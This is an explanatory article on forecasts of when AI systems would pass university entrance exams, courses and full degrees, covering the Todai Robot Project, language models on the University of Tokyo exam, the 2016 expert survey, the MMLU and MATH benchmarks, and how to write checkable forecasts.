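# Forecasting when AI systems will pass university coursework and complete a degree

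## What it means for an AI system to pass a course or a degree

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) at university are predictions that an AI system will do academic work well enough to pass, by some date or with some probability. People were making them well before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced most students to such systems. Some forecasts were about passing an entrance exam, others about passing a course or earning a degree. Many of the predicted dates have gone by, so readers can check those forecasts against what AI systems had done by then.

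Looking up whether an AI system has passed is fiddly, mostly because "pass" can mean anything from 60% on a midterm to a bachelor's degree, which are years apart for a student. In the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's Robot College Student Test, as summarized in Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence*, a machine must enrol at a university, pass the same classes as the humans and obtain a degree. Many later claims that AI has "passed" are based on a much lower standard.

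### Language models, reasoning models and agents

A language model, such as the one ChatGPT runs on, is a program that has been trained on large amounts of text and answers written prompts with text.

A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through a problem at length before it answers, using more computing power on intermediate steps. The first ones appeared in late 2024. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, credit this approach with especially large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science, the kind that make up much of the homework in a technical degree. They also reported in February 2026 that leading systems still had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer workflows. This limitation is relevant to a fifteen-week course, which is a long workflow.

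An agent is a language model that can also operate software, such as a browser, over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the condition that the agent works "with little to no human oversight". This condition matters for coursework because if a student helps the agent whenever it gets stuck, for example on a login page, it is hard to say whether the agent or the student took the course.

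### How a US bachelor's degree fits together

Forecasts and tests come from several countries, but the US degree is a convenient example because its requirements are public and easy to count. A student needs 120 credits, and a typical course carries three, so a degree takes about forty courses, usually over four years.

Illinois state regulations (available on Justia) set the 120-credit minimum. Accreditors, the bodies that vouch for a university's standards, also treat 120 as the norm, though they have begun to allow exceptions. SACSCOC's *Reduced-Credit Undergraduate Degrees* (2026), a policy from the main accreditor for the American South, allows degrees of 90 credits or more in applied fields that lead straight to employment, as long as the university uses a name like "Reduced-Hour Bachelor of". New England's accreditor, NECHE, also wants a distinguishing prefix (*Guidance for Proposals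 for Reduced Credit Baccalaureate Degrees*, 2026). So a forecaster who writes "bachelor's degree" now has to say whether reduced-credit degrees count, since they can be ten courses shorter.

*§ 600.2 Definitions*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), defines one semester credit as at least an hour of class and two hours of work outside class each week for about fifteen weeks. That comes to at least 45 hours per credit, 135 for a three-credit course and 5,400 for a 120-credit degree. Universities can count equivalent hours in a laboratory, a studio or an internship, or assess learning directly instead of counting hours. But an institution that does no teaching and only gives credit for exams set by other organisations does not have an "educational program" in the federal sense, so passing a set of exams does not by itself amount to a degree.

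The credits must also cover both general education, the broad first courses that every student takes, and the major, the student's main subject. Universities usually require students to earn some of their credits at the university itself. Under Bellevue University's *Bachelor's Degree Requirements*, for instance, a student must take at least 30 credits at Bellevue, including at least 12 in upper-level courses in the major. Online courses count the same as classroom courses.

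Each course's syllabus assigns weights to the graded components. If component $i$ has weight $w_i$ and the student scores $s_i$ on it, the course grade is $\sum_i w_i s_i$. One component is normally a final exam, and the rest is coursework, which can include problem sets, essays, code, lab reports, projects and discussion posts. Courses range from those where the final counts for nearly the whole grade to those with no exam. Some instructors also require students to pass the final to pass the course, regardless of the weighted sum.

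Some degree requirements can't be met by submitting text. Chemistry students do lab work, and nursing and teaching students go on placements. Students may also have to take oral exams, present group projects, attend seminars where the instructor records attendance, and defend a thesis before a committee.

Identity is also a requirement. US accreditors must make sure that a university offering online courses has a process for establishing that the student who registered is the one taking part, according to *Student Identity Verification* by WCET, a membership body for digital learning in higher education. The federal rule, which covers only distance education, used to give examples of compliance, including a secure login. Officials removed the examples in July 2020 because they worried that some universities were issuing a login and doing nothing more. Federal definitions also describe a "regular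 student" as "a person" enrolled to obtain a degree or other credential. This suggests that the drafters did not have software in mind, but it probably would not stop a university from giving software a diploma, because the wording belongs to the rules on which institutions qualify for federal student aid.

In an essay, the literary scholar Hollis Robbins imagines Claude, Anthropic's language model, applying to college under an invented persona and signing up for online courses with no live sessions. It completes its general education requirements, persuades an adviser to work with it virtually, majors in a technical field and reaches 120 credits in two or three years. The registrar checks the list of requirements and the trustees confer the degree. Robbins concludes that AI can already "earn the whole degree".

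This is a thought experiment, though, and she assumes Claude gets past several of the hard steps. Claude has no legal identity or address, "but let's say Claude passes this hurdle". She says it could excel in its major "with some modifications to the assessment process", such as simulated lab work, but she would steer it away from dance, nursing and laboratory science. A reader who teaches finance replied that Claude would fail finance classes too, because they meet in person and attendance counts. The essay makes a convincing case that few of the obstacles are in the written work.

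### Four levels of passing

It helps to separate four achievements and to keep the same names for them throughout.

A system passes an *exam* when its answers reach the pass mark. It passes a *course* when its overall weighted grade, including coursework, reaches the pass mark. The College Fix, a US news site, reported a claim that ChatGPT did this by earning a B in an undergraduate aerospace engineering course at the University of Illinois. A system passes the *written work of a programme* when it passes every exam and assignment that can be answered in writing, across a whole degree plan. It has an *awarded degree* when a university has admitted it, counted its credits, confirmed that it met the lab, thesis and identity-check requirements, and conferred the title.

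These milestones do not follow a strict order. A system could do all the written work of forty courses and still fail every one that has a heavily weighted lab. It can also pass an exam but fail the course, or fail the exam and still pass the course, as an invented example shows.

Suppose Statistics 101 is worth three credits and has a pass mark of 60 points out of 100. On campus, students attend a weekly lab where an assistant takes attendance, and they present a group project in person. The online section weights each component of the grade the same way, but students upload their lab files and write up a project alone. System A takes the campus version and can submit only text. System B, an agent, takes the online section. It does well on assignments but misreads the hand-drawn graphs that make up much of the final exam.

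| Component | Weight | System A: score | Points | System B: score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem sets | 20 | 90% | 18 | 95% | 19 |
| Weekly lab | 20 | 0% | 0 | 90% | 18 |
| Project | 20 | 0% | 0 | 85% | 17 |
| Final exam | 40 | 95% | 38 | 40% | 16 |
| Total | 100 | | 56 | | 70 |

System A does much better than System B on the final exam but fails the course by four points. System B passes the course comfortably despite failing the final, unless the instructor requires a passing grade on it.

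Now suppose a researcher decides that labs and presentations are irrelevant for a language model, and grades System A only on what it handed in. The same answers now earn 56 of the 60 points available, or 93%, which is an A at many universities. This is a legitimate way to measure how well a system does statistics problems, but it is not the grade that a student who handed in the same work would get. Before relying on a course grade reported for an AI system, it helps to know how the grader treated the missing parts.

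### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast is checkable if people who disagree about it today would have to agree, when the time comes, on whether it came true. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public events, describes a test for this in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*. It calls this the Clairvoyance Test and credits it to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant who could see the future would be able to give a definite answer. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as decline. Metaculus recommends breaking such a question into several specific ones, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050.

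A checkable forecast about AI at university needs a date or a probability, preferably both. A date alone doesn't show how sure the forecaster was, since "by 2030" could come from someone who thinks it slightly more likely than not or from someone who is almost certain. If the forecast includes a probability, others can score it afterwards, usually with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not).

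A forecast also needs a passing standard and resolution criteria, the written rule for deciding whether the forecast came true. That rule should include three things that people often leave out.

Whether a pass is credible depends partly on the grader. An instructor who knows that a machine wrote a script may mark it more harshly or more kindly. Blind marking, in which the grader does not know which scripts the machine wrote, prevents this bias. A researcher who marks their own system's output is a weaker judge than the person who teaches the course.

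The meaning of a score also depends on which aids the system can use, such as web search, a calculator or the textbook. Human help matters too, such as describing the diagrams in words or picking the best of several answers.

The number of attempts allowed per course can matter more than anything else. If a system has a 95% chance of passing any given course and failures are independent, its chance of passing forty courses is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. With one retake allowed per course, its chance of passing each course rises to 99.75%, and its chance of passing all forty rises to about 90%. Real failures are not independent, since a system that cannot do lab work will fail the lab course twice. Two forecasters who agree about how capable the system is could still disagree about whether it will complete a degree, because only one of them assumed retakes.

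Metaculus also advises question writers to deal with edge cases in advance and to have a fall-back if the expected source of evidence never appears. With all this in hand, the claim "AI will pass college by 2030" comes apart quickly. It has no level, no grader and no rule on help or retakes. Even the date is loose, as "by 2030" might mean before that year starts or before it ends. Here are four replacements, one for each level, to which the forecaster would add a probability:

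1. Exam: before 1 January 2030, a language model will reach the pass mark on the final exam of a third-year economics course at an accredited US university. The questions are new that term. The course's own instructor marks the answers blind, mixed in with the students' scripts. The model has no web access and no human help, and it gets one attempt.
2. Course: before 1 January 2030, an agent will finish a three-credit course at an accredited US university with a C or better. The university has agreed to the test. The instructor grades every component on the published weights, and anything missing scores zero. The agent may use whatever students may use, but no person operates it or edits its work, and it gets one attempt, to the students' deadlines.
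3. Written work of a programme: before 1 January 2030, one agent will pass all the written exams and coursework for the forty courses of a published US bachelor's plan, with a C average. Examiners from the department that offers the degree do the marking, and before the test starts they publish a list of the non-written parts that it omits. The agent may use any software but no human help, and may retake each course once.
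4. Awarded degree: before 1 January 2030, an accredited US university will confer a bachelor's degree of at least 120 credits on an AI system that enrolled openly as one. The university's own staff grade every course, under their normal rules on aids and retakes. Honorary and reduced-credit degrees do not count. A public statement from the university settles the matter, and if none has appeared by 31 March 2030, the forecast is false.

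Someone could assign a probability of 99% to the first and 1% to the fourth without contradicting themselves, which shows how vague the original sentence was.

Without the word "openly", the fourth forecast might also come true when a person enrols, has an agent do everything and collects the diploma. Robbins points out that a student using Claude can pass any course that Claude can pass easily. But in that case the university has awarded the degree to a human for work that a machine did, which needs a separate question. That question would be difficult to resolve, since the people best placed to confirm what happened have good reason to keep quiet.

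## 2003 to 2019: purpose-built exam systems and the first dated predictions

Before language models, anyone who wanted a computer to take an exam had to write a program for that exam. The people who wrote these programs were among the first to name a year by which a machine would reach an academic goal. Nearly all of them aimed at the first of the four levels of passing, the exam, and often at an entrance exam, which students take before starting university.

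Project Halo was an early attempt to build AI systems that could answer exam questions. Vulcan, a company owned by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, paid three teams to encode 70 pages of the syllabus for Advanced Placement (AP) chemistry, a course that US high-school students take for university credit. The teams wrote out the chemistry by hand as formal rules and translated the exam questions into a notation that their programs could process, so the programs didn't have to interpret English. In *Project Halo*, Friedland and colleagues (2004) reported that all three systems did about as well as the median human, at a cost of roughly $10,000 per page of syllabus. The pilot had a six-month deadline, but Vulcan set none for its larger aim, a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer questions across the sciences.

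### The Todai Robot Project

In 2011 Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) set out to get a computer program into the University of Tokyo, or Todai, the country's most selective university. The mathematician Noriko Arai directed the project, which aimed for a high score on the National Center Test for University Admissions by 2016 and a pass on the university's own entrance exam in 2021 (Tainaka, 2013, *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?*).

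More than half a million high-school graduates took the entirely multiple-choice Center Test every year, according to The Japan Times' *Can a robot get into the University of Tokyo* (2015). The University of Tokyo's own exam requires written answers, including essays and worked mathematics. The university publishes its lowest passing scores, so it was easy to check whether a system had met the goal of passing that exam. The goal of a high score on the Center Test was harder to check because nobody had said what counted as high.

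Yusuke Miyao, one of the project's sub-directors, told Tainaka that the "robot" would be software only. He thought the entrance exam was a sensible next step after chess and quiz shows. Its rules are less clear than those of a board game, but it requires less common sense than a primary-school exam. His example of a hard question was how many days a factory needs to build 12 cars if it builds three a day. A program with no concept of a factory or a car would struggle to turn that question into a formula, although it could calculate integrals easily.

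The team built a separate solver for each subject. The mathematics solver worked in three steps. It converted the text of the question into a logical formula, solved the formula with computer algebra, and wrote out the answer in Japanese. The algebra relied on a method called quantifier elimination, which removes a variable from a statement about real numbers and leaves an equivalent condition on the other variables. For example, suppose a question asks for which values of $b$ and $c$ the equation $x^2+bx+c=0$ has a real solution. The first step produces the formula on the left, and the second step removes $x$:

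$$\exists x\,(x^2+bx+c=0)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad b^2-4c\ge 0$$

This works for any problem made up of polynomial equations and inequalities, which covers a lot of school mathematics. It does not work directly on sines and cosines, so until 2016 the program left some questions blank.

The physics solver simulated the situation instead. For a question about a weight on a spring, it ran simulations with various parameters and chose the option closest to the outcome. In history and other social studies, the program had to decide whether a statement in the exam followed from text it had stored, which is hard when the wording differs. For English, the telecoms company NTT used an older kind of language model, which estimates how natural a sentence sounds, as it described in NTT's *Can you beat TOROBO-kun?*

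### Mock exams, 2013 to 2016

The program took mock exams from Japanese test-preparation companies, which report a "deviation value" as well as a raw score. A candidate with score $x$ gets

$$D = 50 + 10\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the average score and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, so 50 is average and 60 is one standard deviation above it.

In 2013 the mathematics solver tried mock versions of the University of Tokyo's written papers. It completely solved two of the four questions on the humanities paper and two of the six on the science paper, earning a deviation value of about 60 on each. NII (2013) acknowledged that people had helped with parts of the text.

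The 2015 mock of the Center Test was the project's best-known result. Slides on the website of Japan's Cabinet Office break it down by subject:

| Subject | Full marks | Program | National average | Deviation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 200 | 90 | 105.4 | 45.1 |
| Mathematics IA | 100 | 75 | 45.5 | 64.0 |
| Mathematics IIB | 100 | 77 | 42.8 | 65.8 |
| English (written) | 200 | 80 | 86.0 | 48.4 |
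| English (listening) | 50 | 16 | 24.6 | 40.5 |
| Physics | 100 | 42 | 49.4 | 46.5 |
| Japanese history | 100 | 55 | 46.6 | 54.8 |
| World history | 100 | 76 | 45.9 | 66.5 |
| Total | 950 | 511 | 416.4 | 57.8 |

A deviation value of 57.8 would put the program ahead of about 78% of candidates if the scores followed a bell curve. The test company gave it at least an 80% chance of admission at 474 of 750 universities. But it scored below average in Japanese, both English papers and physics. Its lead came from mathematics and history, where it could convert a question into algebra or match it against stored facts.

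In June 2016 the program scored 525 against a national average of 454.8 (NII, 2016). Its score rose by 14 points, but the average rose by 38, and its deviation value slipped to 57.1. Its physics score rose by 20 points, so its scores in the other subjects fell by a combined six points.

Performance in mathematics was still improving quickly. Fujitsu (2016), whose laboratory built the algebra software, described a way to convert common trigonometry problems into a form that quantifier elimination could handle. The solver then scored 80 of 120 on a mock of the University of Tokyo's science-track mathematics paper. It got four of the six questions fully correct, with no human help after someone typed in the text. Its deviation value was 76.2 among people preparing for that university's exam. A year earlier it had scored 20 points on another company's mock. The physics result was less independent,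 because people still helped set up the simulations.

On 14 November 2016, the day Fujitsu and NII published these results, the team announced that it was giving up on passing the University of Tokyo's entrance exam. It had hoped to pass by March 2022, the end of Japan's 2021 fiscal year, according to The Japan Times (2016). Arai said AI was bad at questions requiring "the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum".

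The program was a long way from admission to the University of Tokyo. The university's *令和７(2025)年度 一般選抜（前期日程）第１段階選抜合格者成績及び第２次学力試験合格者成績* (2025) lists 717 out of 1,000, or 72%, as the lowest national test score to pass the first cut in any track that year. The program scored 55% on its 2016 mock exam. The tests and years differ, but a candidate at that level would probably not have been allowed to sit the written exam, which supplies 440 of the final 550 points.

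The Todai systems also had more help than a student gets. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019), a paper on an American exam-taking program called Aristo, reports that researchers modified or annotated some of the questions before giving them to the systems.

### China's AI-MATHS and a late result in English

A company in Chengdu tried something similar with the mathematics paper of the gaokao, China's university entrance exam. The state news agency Xinhua reported that the company's program, AI-MATHS, scored 105 out of 150 in 22 minutes in June 2017. The program had trouble with ordinary words such as "students" and "teachers". The company's chief executive, Lin Hui, hoped it would score more than 130 the following year. That goal was much easier to check than "a high score", though it covered only one subject.

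Work on the Todai solvers continued after the team dropped its main goal. NII's *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam* (2019) reports that NTT's system scored 185 out of 200 on the written English paper of the 2019 Center Test, with a deviation value of 64.1. The 2015 program had scored 80 on its mock exam. NII (2019) credited deep learning, in which a program learns patterns from large amounts of data instead of following rules that people write. NTT's team adapted the technique to the exam, which raised the score by more than 30 points over a simple application of it.

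So the limit Arai had described was already weakening in one subject less than three years after the team gave up. Other researchers did not treat this as decisive. *From LSAT*, an August 2021 paper on law-school admission questions, still described the Todai and gaokao work as stuck on reading comprehension that needs common sense.

### Language models take the Tokyo exam, 2024 to 2026

LifePrompt, an AI company in Tokyo, has given the University of Tokyo's exam to language models every year since 2024. Teachers from Kawaijuku, a large cram school, mark the written answers. In 2024 GPT-4 failed in every track.

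Two reasoning models passed in 2025, when LifePrompt and Kawaijuku ran that year's test with the newspaper Nikkei. The AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo (2025) listed the scores in *AIの最新動向とエコシステムの展開*. OpenAI's o1 scored 374 out of 550 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 369. The lowest successful applicant to Science III, the hardest track, which leads to medicine, scored 368.67. R1 passed by a third of a point, so slightly stricter marking of a single essay would have failed it. The lowest passing scores in the other five tracks were between 313 and 336, so a pass in at least one track was more secure than a pass in Science III.

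OpenAI's model scored only 38 of 120 on that year's science-track mathematics paper, according to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026). It must have passed because of its scores in other subjects. The Todai solver had scored 80 on its mock mathematics paper nine years earlier, although a mock and a real paper are not strictly comparable.

The same article quotes a LifePrompt official as saying that the previous year's ChatGPT had not come close to passing. This conflicts with the 2025 scores and with The Straits Times' *ChatGPT passes Japan top universities’ entrance exams with highest scores* (2026). The official added that reaching the top score had taken two years, so he was probably thinking of 2024.

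By 2026, AI models could pass the University of Tokyo entrance exam by a wide margin. The Korean journalist Hwang (2026) reports in *2년 전엔 탈락했는데…챗GPT, 도쿄대 입시 ‘수석 합격’ 점수 받아* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 503.59 in the science track, 50 points more than the best human applicant, and 452 in humanities, against the best human's 434. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview also beat the top human in Science III, with 496.54. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did not, but it cleared the lowest passing score in every track by more than 100 points. GPT-5.2 got full marks in mathematics and about 90% in English, but only 25% on essay-style questions in subjects such as world history. LifePrompt and the markers thought the models were weak at selecting information, organising an answer and working out what the examiner wanted.

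Contamination probably doesn't explain GPT-5.2's scores. LifePrompt switched off web search, and OpenAI had released the model in December 2025, two months before the exam. Nagase, which runs the Toshin cram schools, also gave the written papers to three models immediately after each exam session, before answers could circulate online. Nagase's *2026年東大二次試験、最新ＡＩが理三合格レベルを突破、９割に迫る* (2026) reports that all three scored above 80% in both humanities and science. Toshin's staff marked the scripts against answers they had written that day, and ranked Claude first and GPT-5.2 last. LifePrompt's order was the reverse, but Nagase used newer versions of Claude and Gemini. The evidence for a comfortable pass is strong, but the ranking of the models is much less certain.

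Toshin's test also showed weaknesses that can't be seen in a total score. Claude did the calculations for a question about a region of the plane but could not draw the region. In Japanese history, the models tended to summarise the source documents instead of explaining them in historians' terms.

The national multiple-choice test, now called the Common Test, was easier for the models. ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 66% in 2024 to 91% in 2025 and 97% in 2026, according to Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects*. Results still vary by product. In an informal test on South Korea's entrance exam in November 2026, the paid Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 74 English and mathematics questions correctly, while the free version of ChatGPT got 32 of the 46 mathematics questions right (Jung, 2026, *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math CSAT questions*).

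Software unrelated to the Todai project achieved the project's main goal about three years after its deadline.

### The degree as a test, and a robot in a philosophy class

These systems attempted only exams. Ben Goertzel's Robot College Student Test requires a system to earn a degree. He offered it in *New Scientist* in 2012 as his criterion for artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with the broad abilities of a human mind.

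In the same year, Goertzel co-authored *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams et al., 2012), a roadmap that proposed seven scenarios as milestones. They included preschool learning, school learning, and a test from the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak in which a robot enters an unfamiliar house and makes coffee. The college test fits at the far end of the school scenarios, since a student has to combine reading, conversation, planning and physical work for years. But the roadmap arranges its milestones by the abilities they require rather than by year. Goertzel's test set a standard for success but no deadline, so it can't be judged early or late. Most predictions that put a year on a full degree came after ChatGPT.

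In autumn 2017, a robot called BINA48 took part in a course on the philosophy of love at Notre Dame de Namur University in California. BINA48 is a talking head and shoulders modelled on a living woman, Bina Rothblatt. It joined discussions by video call, gave a presentation with a classmate and debated with cadets from West Point, the US military academy. News reports described it as the first robot to complete a college course.

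BINA48's participation was a reasonable classroom exercise, but it did not test whether a machine could pass the course. A test would have needed a pass mark that BINA48 could miss, work graded on the same terms as the other students', and a rule about what its human team could prepare for it. Without these, "completed" means little more than that the robot took part until the end of term.

### What researchers expected in 2016

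In the year the Todai team gave up, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach a list of milestones. They contacted everyone who had published at two leading conferences in 2015, and 352 people replied, about one in five. Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues (2018) published the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

One of the milestones was writing an essay for a high-school history class that would earn a high grade and get past plagiarism detectors. The example question was how whaling affected the industrial revolution. Respondents estimated when this would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of being feasible by 2026.

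AI probably reached this milestone about three years earlier than the survey's forecast. ChatGPT was writing passable school essays from November 2022. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned a 5, the top grade, on the AP exam in US history, which includes essays. Plagiarism detectors in 2016 looked for copied text, and newly generated prose contains little of it. Since the survey was about feasibility rather than a public demonstration, the true date may be slightly earlier.

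However, the result depends on who marks the essays. GPT-5.2 scored 25% on Tokyo's history-style essays in 2026, the year of the median forecast. Those questions are for applicants to Japan's hardest university, and a high grade from an ordinary history teacher is much easier to get. But a forecaster who had Tokyo's essays in mind could fairly claim that the milestone was still unmet.

Patrick Levermore scored the survey in March 2023, in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. By his count, the researchers had expected nine of the milestones by then, and ten had happened. The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything. Multiplying all the predicted waiting times by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing them by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29. Levermore decided for himself which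 milestones had happened, and some of those decisions were close, but his scoring does not suggest that the forecasts were generally too late.

### Why the goals were early and the essay forecast late

The Todai goals were not really forecasts. NII wanted to reunite a field that had split into specialities in the 1980s and to attract young researchers, and an ambitious target helps with both. Arai made clear that passing the exam was not the ultimate purpose, according to Government of Japan (2016). Nobody attached a probability to the 2021 target. A goal with a one-in-four chance of success can be well worth pursuing, even though it would make a bad prediction. In 2016, the team judged that it would not reach the goal by March 2022. GPT-4's failure in 2024 suggests that the team was right.

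The researchers also seem to have extrapolated from the easy questions. In 2013 Takuya Matsuzaki, who worked on the mathematics solver, estimated that its design could in principle handle about half of the Center Test questions. He thought the team could reach the passing line by starting with what was easy for computers and gradually widening the range. But each extension covered only one more type of question. Trigonometry required a new conversion method, for example, which did not help with English. Project Halo had a simpler version of the same problem, because every new page of chemistry meant paying someone to encode it. Most of the questions left at the end required understanding ordinary text, which no subject's solver could do well.

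This same bottleneck probably explains why AI systems could write the essay sooner than the survey respondents expected. The systems available in 2016 could barely read an exam question. Training on large amounts of text later improved reading and writing in every subject at once, so nobody had to build a separate system for history. To predict an earlier date, respondents would have had to foresee a method that hardly anyone was using yet.

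There is also a selection effect, because people who start a ten-year project to pass an exam probably think ten years is enough, while a survey includes people who doubt it. The evidence that the surveyed researchers' predictions were too late comes from one milestone out of many, and Levermore found the survey roughly on time overall. On that milestone, the researchers and the Todai team were both forecasting about ten years ahead, and both missed by roughly three years, with the researchers too late and the Todai team too early.

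## 2020 to 2022: academic benchmarks and the first scored forecasts

It took about ten years to find out how far off the forecasts by the Todai team and the researchers surveyed in 2016 were. From 2020, forecasters could find out much sooner by predicting the best score any AI system would have on a given benchmark by a given date. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an agreed scoring rule. The two most important here, MMLU and MATH, both came from a group led from the University of California, Berkeley. MMLU consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, and MATH of problems from mathematics competitions. Both belong to the exam level, and many of their questions are for school pupils rather than university students.

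### MMLU: 57 subjects, four options

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions. Students collected them by hand from free online sources. They include practice questions for the GRE, a test for applicants to US graduate schools, and for the US medical licensing exam, along with questions written for undergraduate courses and for readers of Oxford University Press books. Some subjects appear at several levels. Physics, for example, has a high-school and a college version. Every subject has at least 100 test questions.

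Each MMLU prompt contains a line naming the subject, up to five sample questions with their answers, and then the real question followed by "Answer:". The model assigns probabilities to A, B, C and D, and the most probable letter counts as its choice. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because free-form text is "notoriously difficult to evaluate". This makes MMLU easy to score consistently, but the test leaves out essays, proofs and reports.

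The 2020 paper "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" tested four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 on multiple-choice questions with four options each. The three smaller versions, with up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about the 25% expected from guessing. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9%. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model than the largest GPT-3, scored 48.9% after its developers had trained it further on other sets of questions and answers.

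For comparison, crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5%. The researchers estimated that experts would score 89.8%, based on the 95th-percentile score on each underlying exam, or an educated guess where no such score was available. The estimate is rough, but forecasters later used about 90% as the mark of expert performance.

GPT-3's scores varied widely by subject, with 69% in US foreign policy and 26% in college chemistry. It did better in college mathematics (35.0%) than in elementary mathematics (29.9%), which involves more calculation. It could state the rule for the order of operations but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

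Some of the answers in MMLU's key are wrong. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 100 questions from each subject and estimated that 6.49% of the benchmark's questions are faulty (*Are We Done with MMLU?*). Virology was the worst subject, with 57 faulty questions out of 100. The key gave the wrong answer to 33 of those 57, and most of the others were unclear or had several correct options.

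Many of the errors probably arose when the questions were copied. In college chemistry, part of a long question sometimes became option A, which pushed the original option D off the list. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that does not appear anywhere.

These errors matter for forecasts because they limit the score a model can reach by answering correctly. When Gema and colleagues left out the faulty virology questions, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 60% to 93%, and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model moved from 16th place to joint first. In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Subject knowledge is unlikely to produce answers that match a wrong key, so Gema and colleagues suspect that some of the questions and answers were in the models' training data. Such contamination raises scores, while errors in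 the key lower them, and nobody knows how much each has changed the average.

### MATH and the model with 10³⁵ parameters

In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from US high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The model has to produce the final answer itself and put it in a marked box. A program compares that answer with the correct one, ignoring the working and any differences in format, such as 0.5 and 1/2.

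The first scores were between 3.0% and 6.9%. For comparison, the researchers gave 20 of the problems to a few university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 40%. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%, losing marks only for arithmetic slips.

They then asked how large a model would have to be to match the student who disliked mathematics. If accuracy kept rising in a straight line with the logarithm of model size, they calculated, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. A line through two of their published results gives the same figure. The smallest GPT-2 model, with 0.1 billion parameters, scored 5.4%, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, scored 6.9%. So a 15-fold increase in size added 1.5 points, and the number of further tenfold increases needed to get from 6.9% to 40% is

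$$\frac{40-6.9}{1.5/\log_{10}15}\approx 26$$

Increasing 1.5 billion parameters tenfold 26 times gives a model with roughly 10³⁵ parameters, almost a trillion trillion times as many as GPT-3's 1.75 × 10¹¹. Hendrycks and colleagues called such a model impractical and concluded that progress would probably need new algorithms. They added that even a score of 40% would be impressive for a machine, though it would have "ramifications for cheating on homework".

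The conclusion about algorithms was right, but the calculation extrapolated over 26 orders of magnitude from a gain of 1.5 percentage points, or about 75 test problems. Anyone who expected to wait decades because of the 10³⁵ figure was relying on very little data.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and co-author of MMLU and MATH, commissioned forecasts on both benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Steinhardt (2022), *AI forecasting one year in*, describes how forecasters predicted the best score on four benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The other two benchmarks were Something Something v2, which tests whether a model can recognise actions in video, and a test based on the CIFAR-10 image set, which tests whether it can recognise images altered to fool it.

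Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, weighted toward the later years. About 60 to 70 people took part, so the prize money averaged about $20 per person per question. Forecasters gave a probability distribution for each score, which made it possible to check both their best guess and their confidence. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* quotes the rule for MMLU, under which a score counted only if the model had not trained specifically on MMLU data and a paper or a laboratory's official channel reported the score by the deadline.

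| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Altered CIFAR-10 images | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results were both outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The forecasters had expected MATH scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, but the 2022 result was already close to the 2025 forecast. Steinhardt had been surprised in 2021 that the forecasters were so optimistic.

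The MATH miss was partly luck, though, because forecasting the best published score also means forecasting when results will be published. The 50.3% came from Minerva, and Google published the result on the day the forecasts were due for scoring. The previous best was about 7%. If Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been nearly six points too high, and people might have cited the contest as evidence that forecasters overestimate AI. The distributions would still have been too narrow, since Google had been building Minerva for some time.

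Steinhardt didn't think poor work by the forecasters was enough to explain the miss, although the payouts were small, many of the participants may have known little about AI, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record, had published a prediction for MATH that was even further off. Lifland later replied that with a better interface the MATH result would still very likely have been above his 95th percentile, though he gave a 40% chance that his MMLU interval would have been wide enough.

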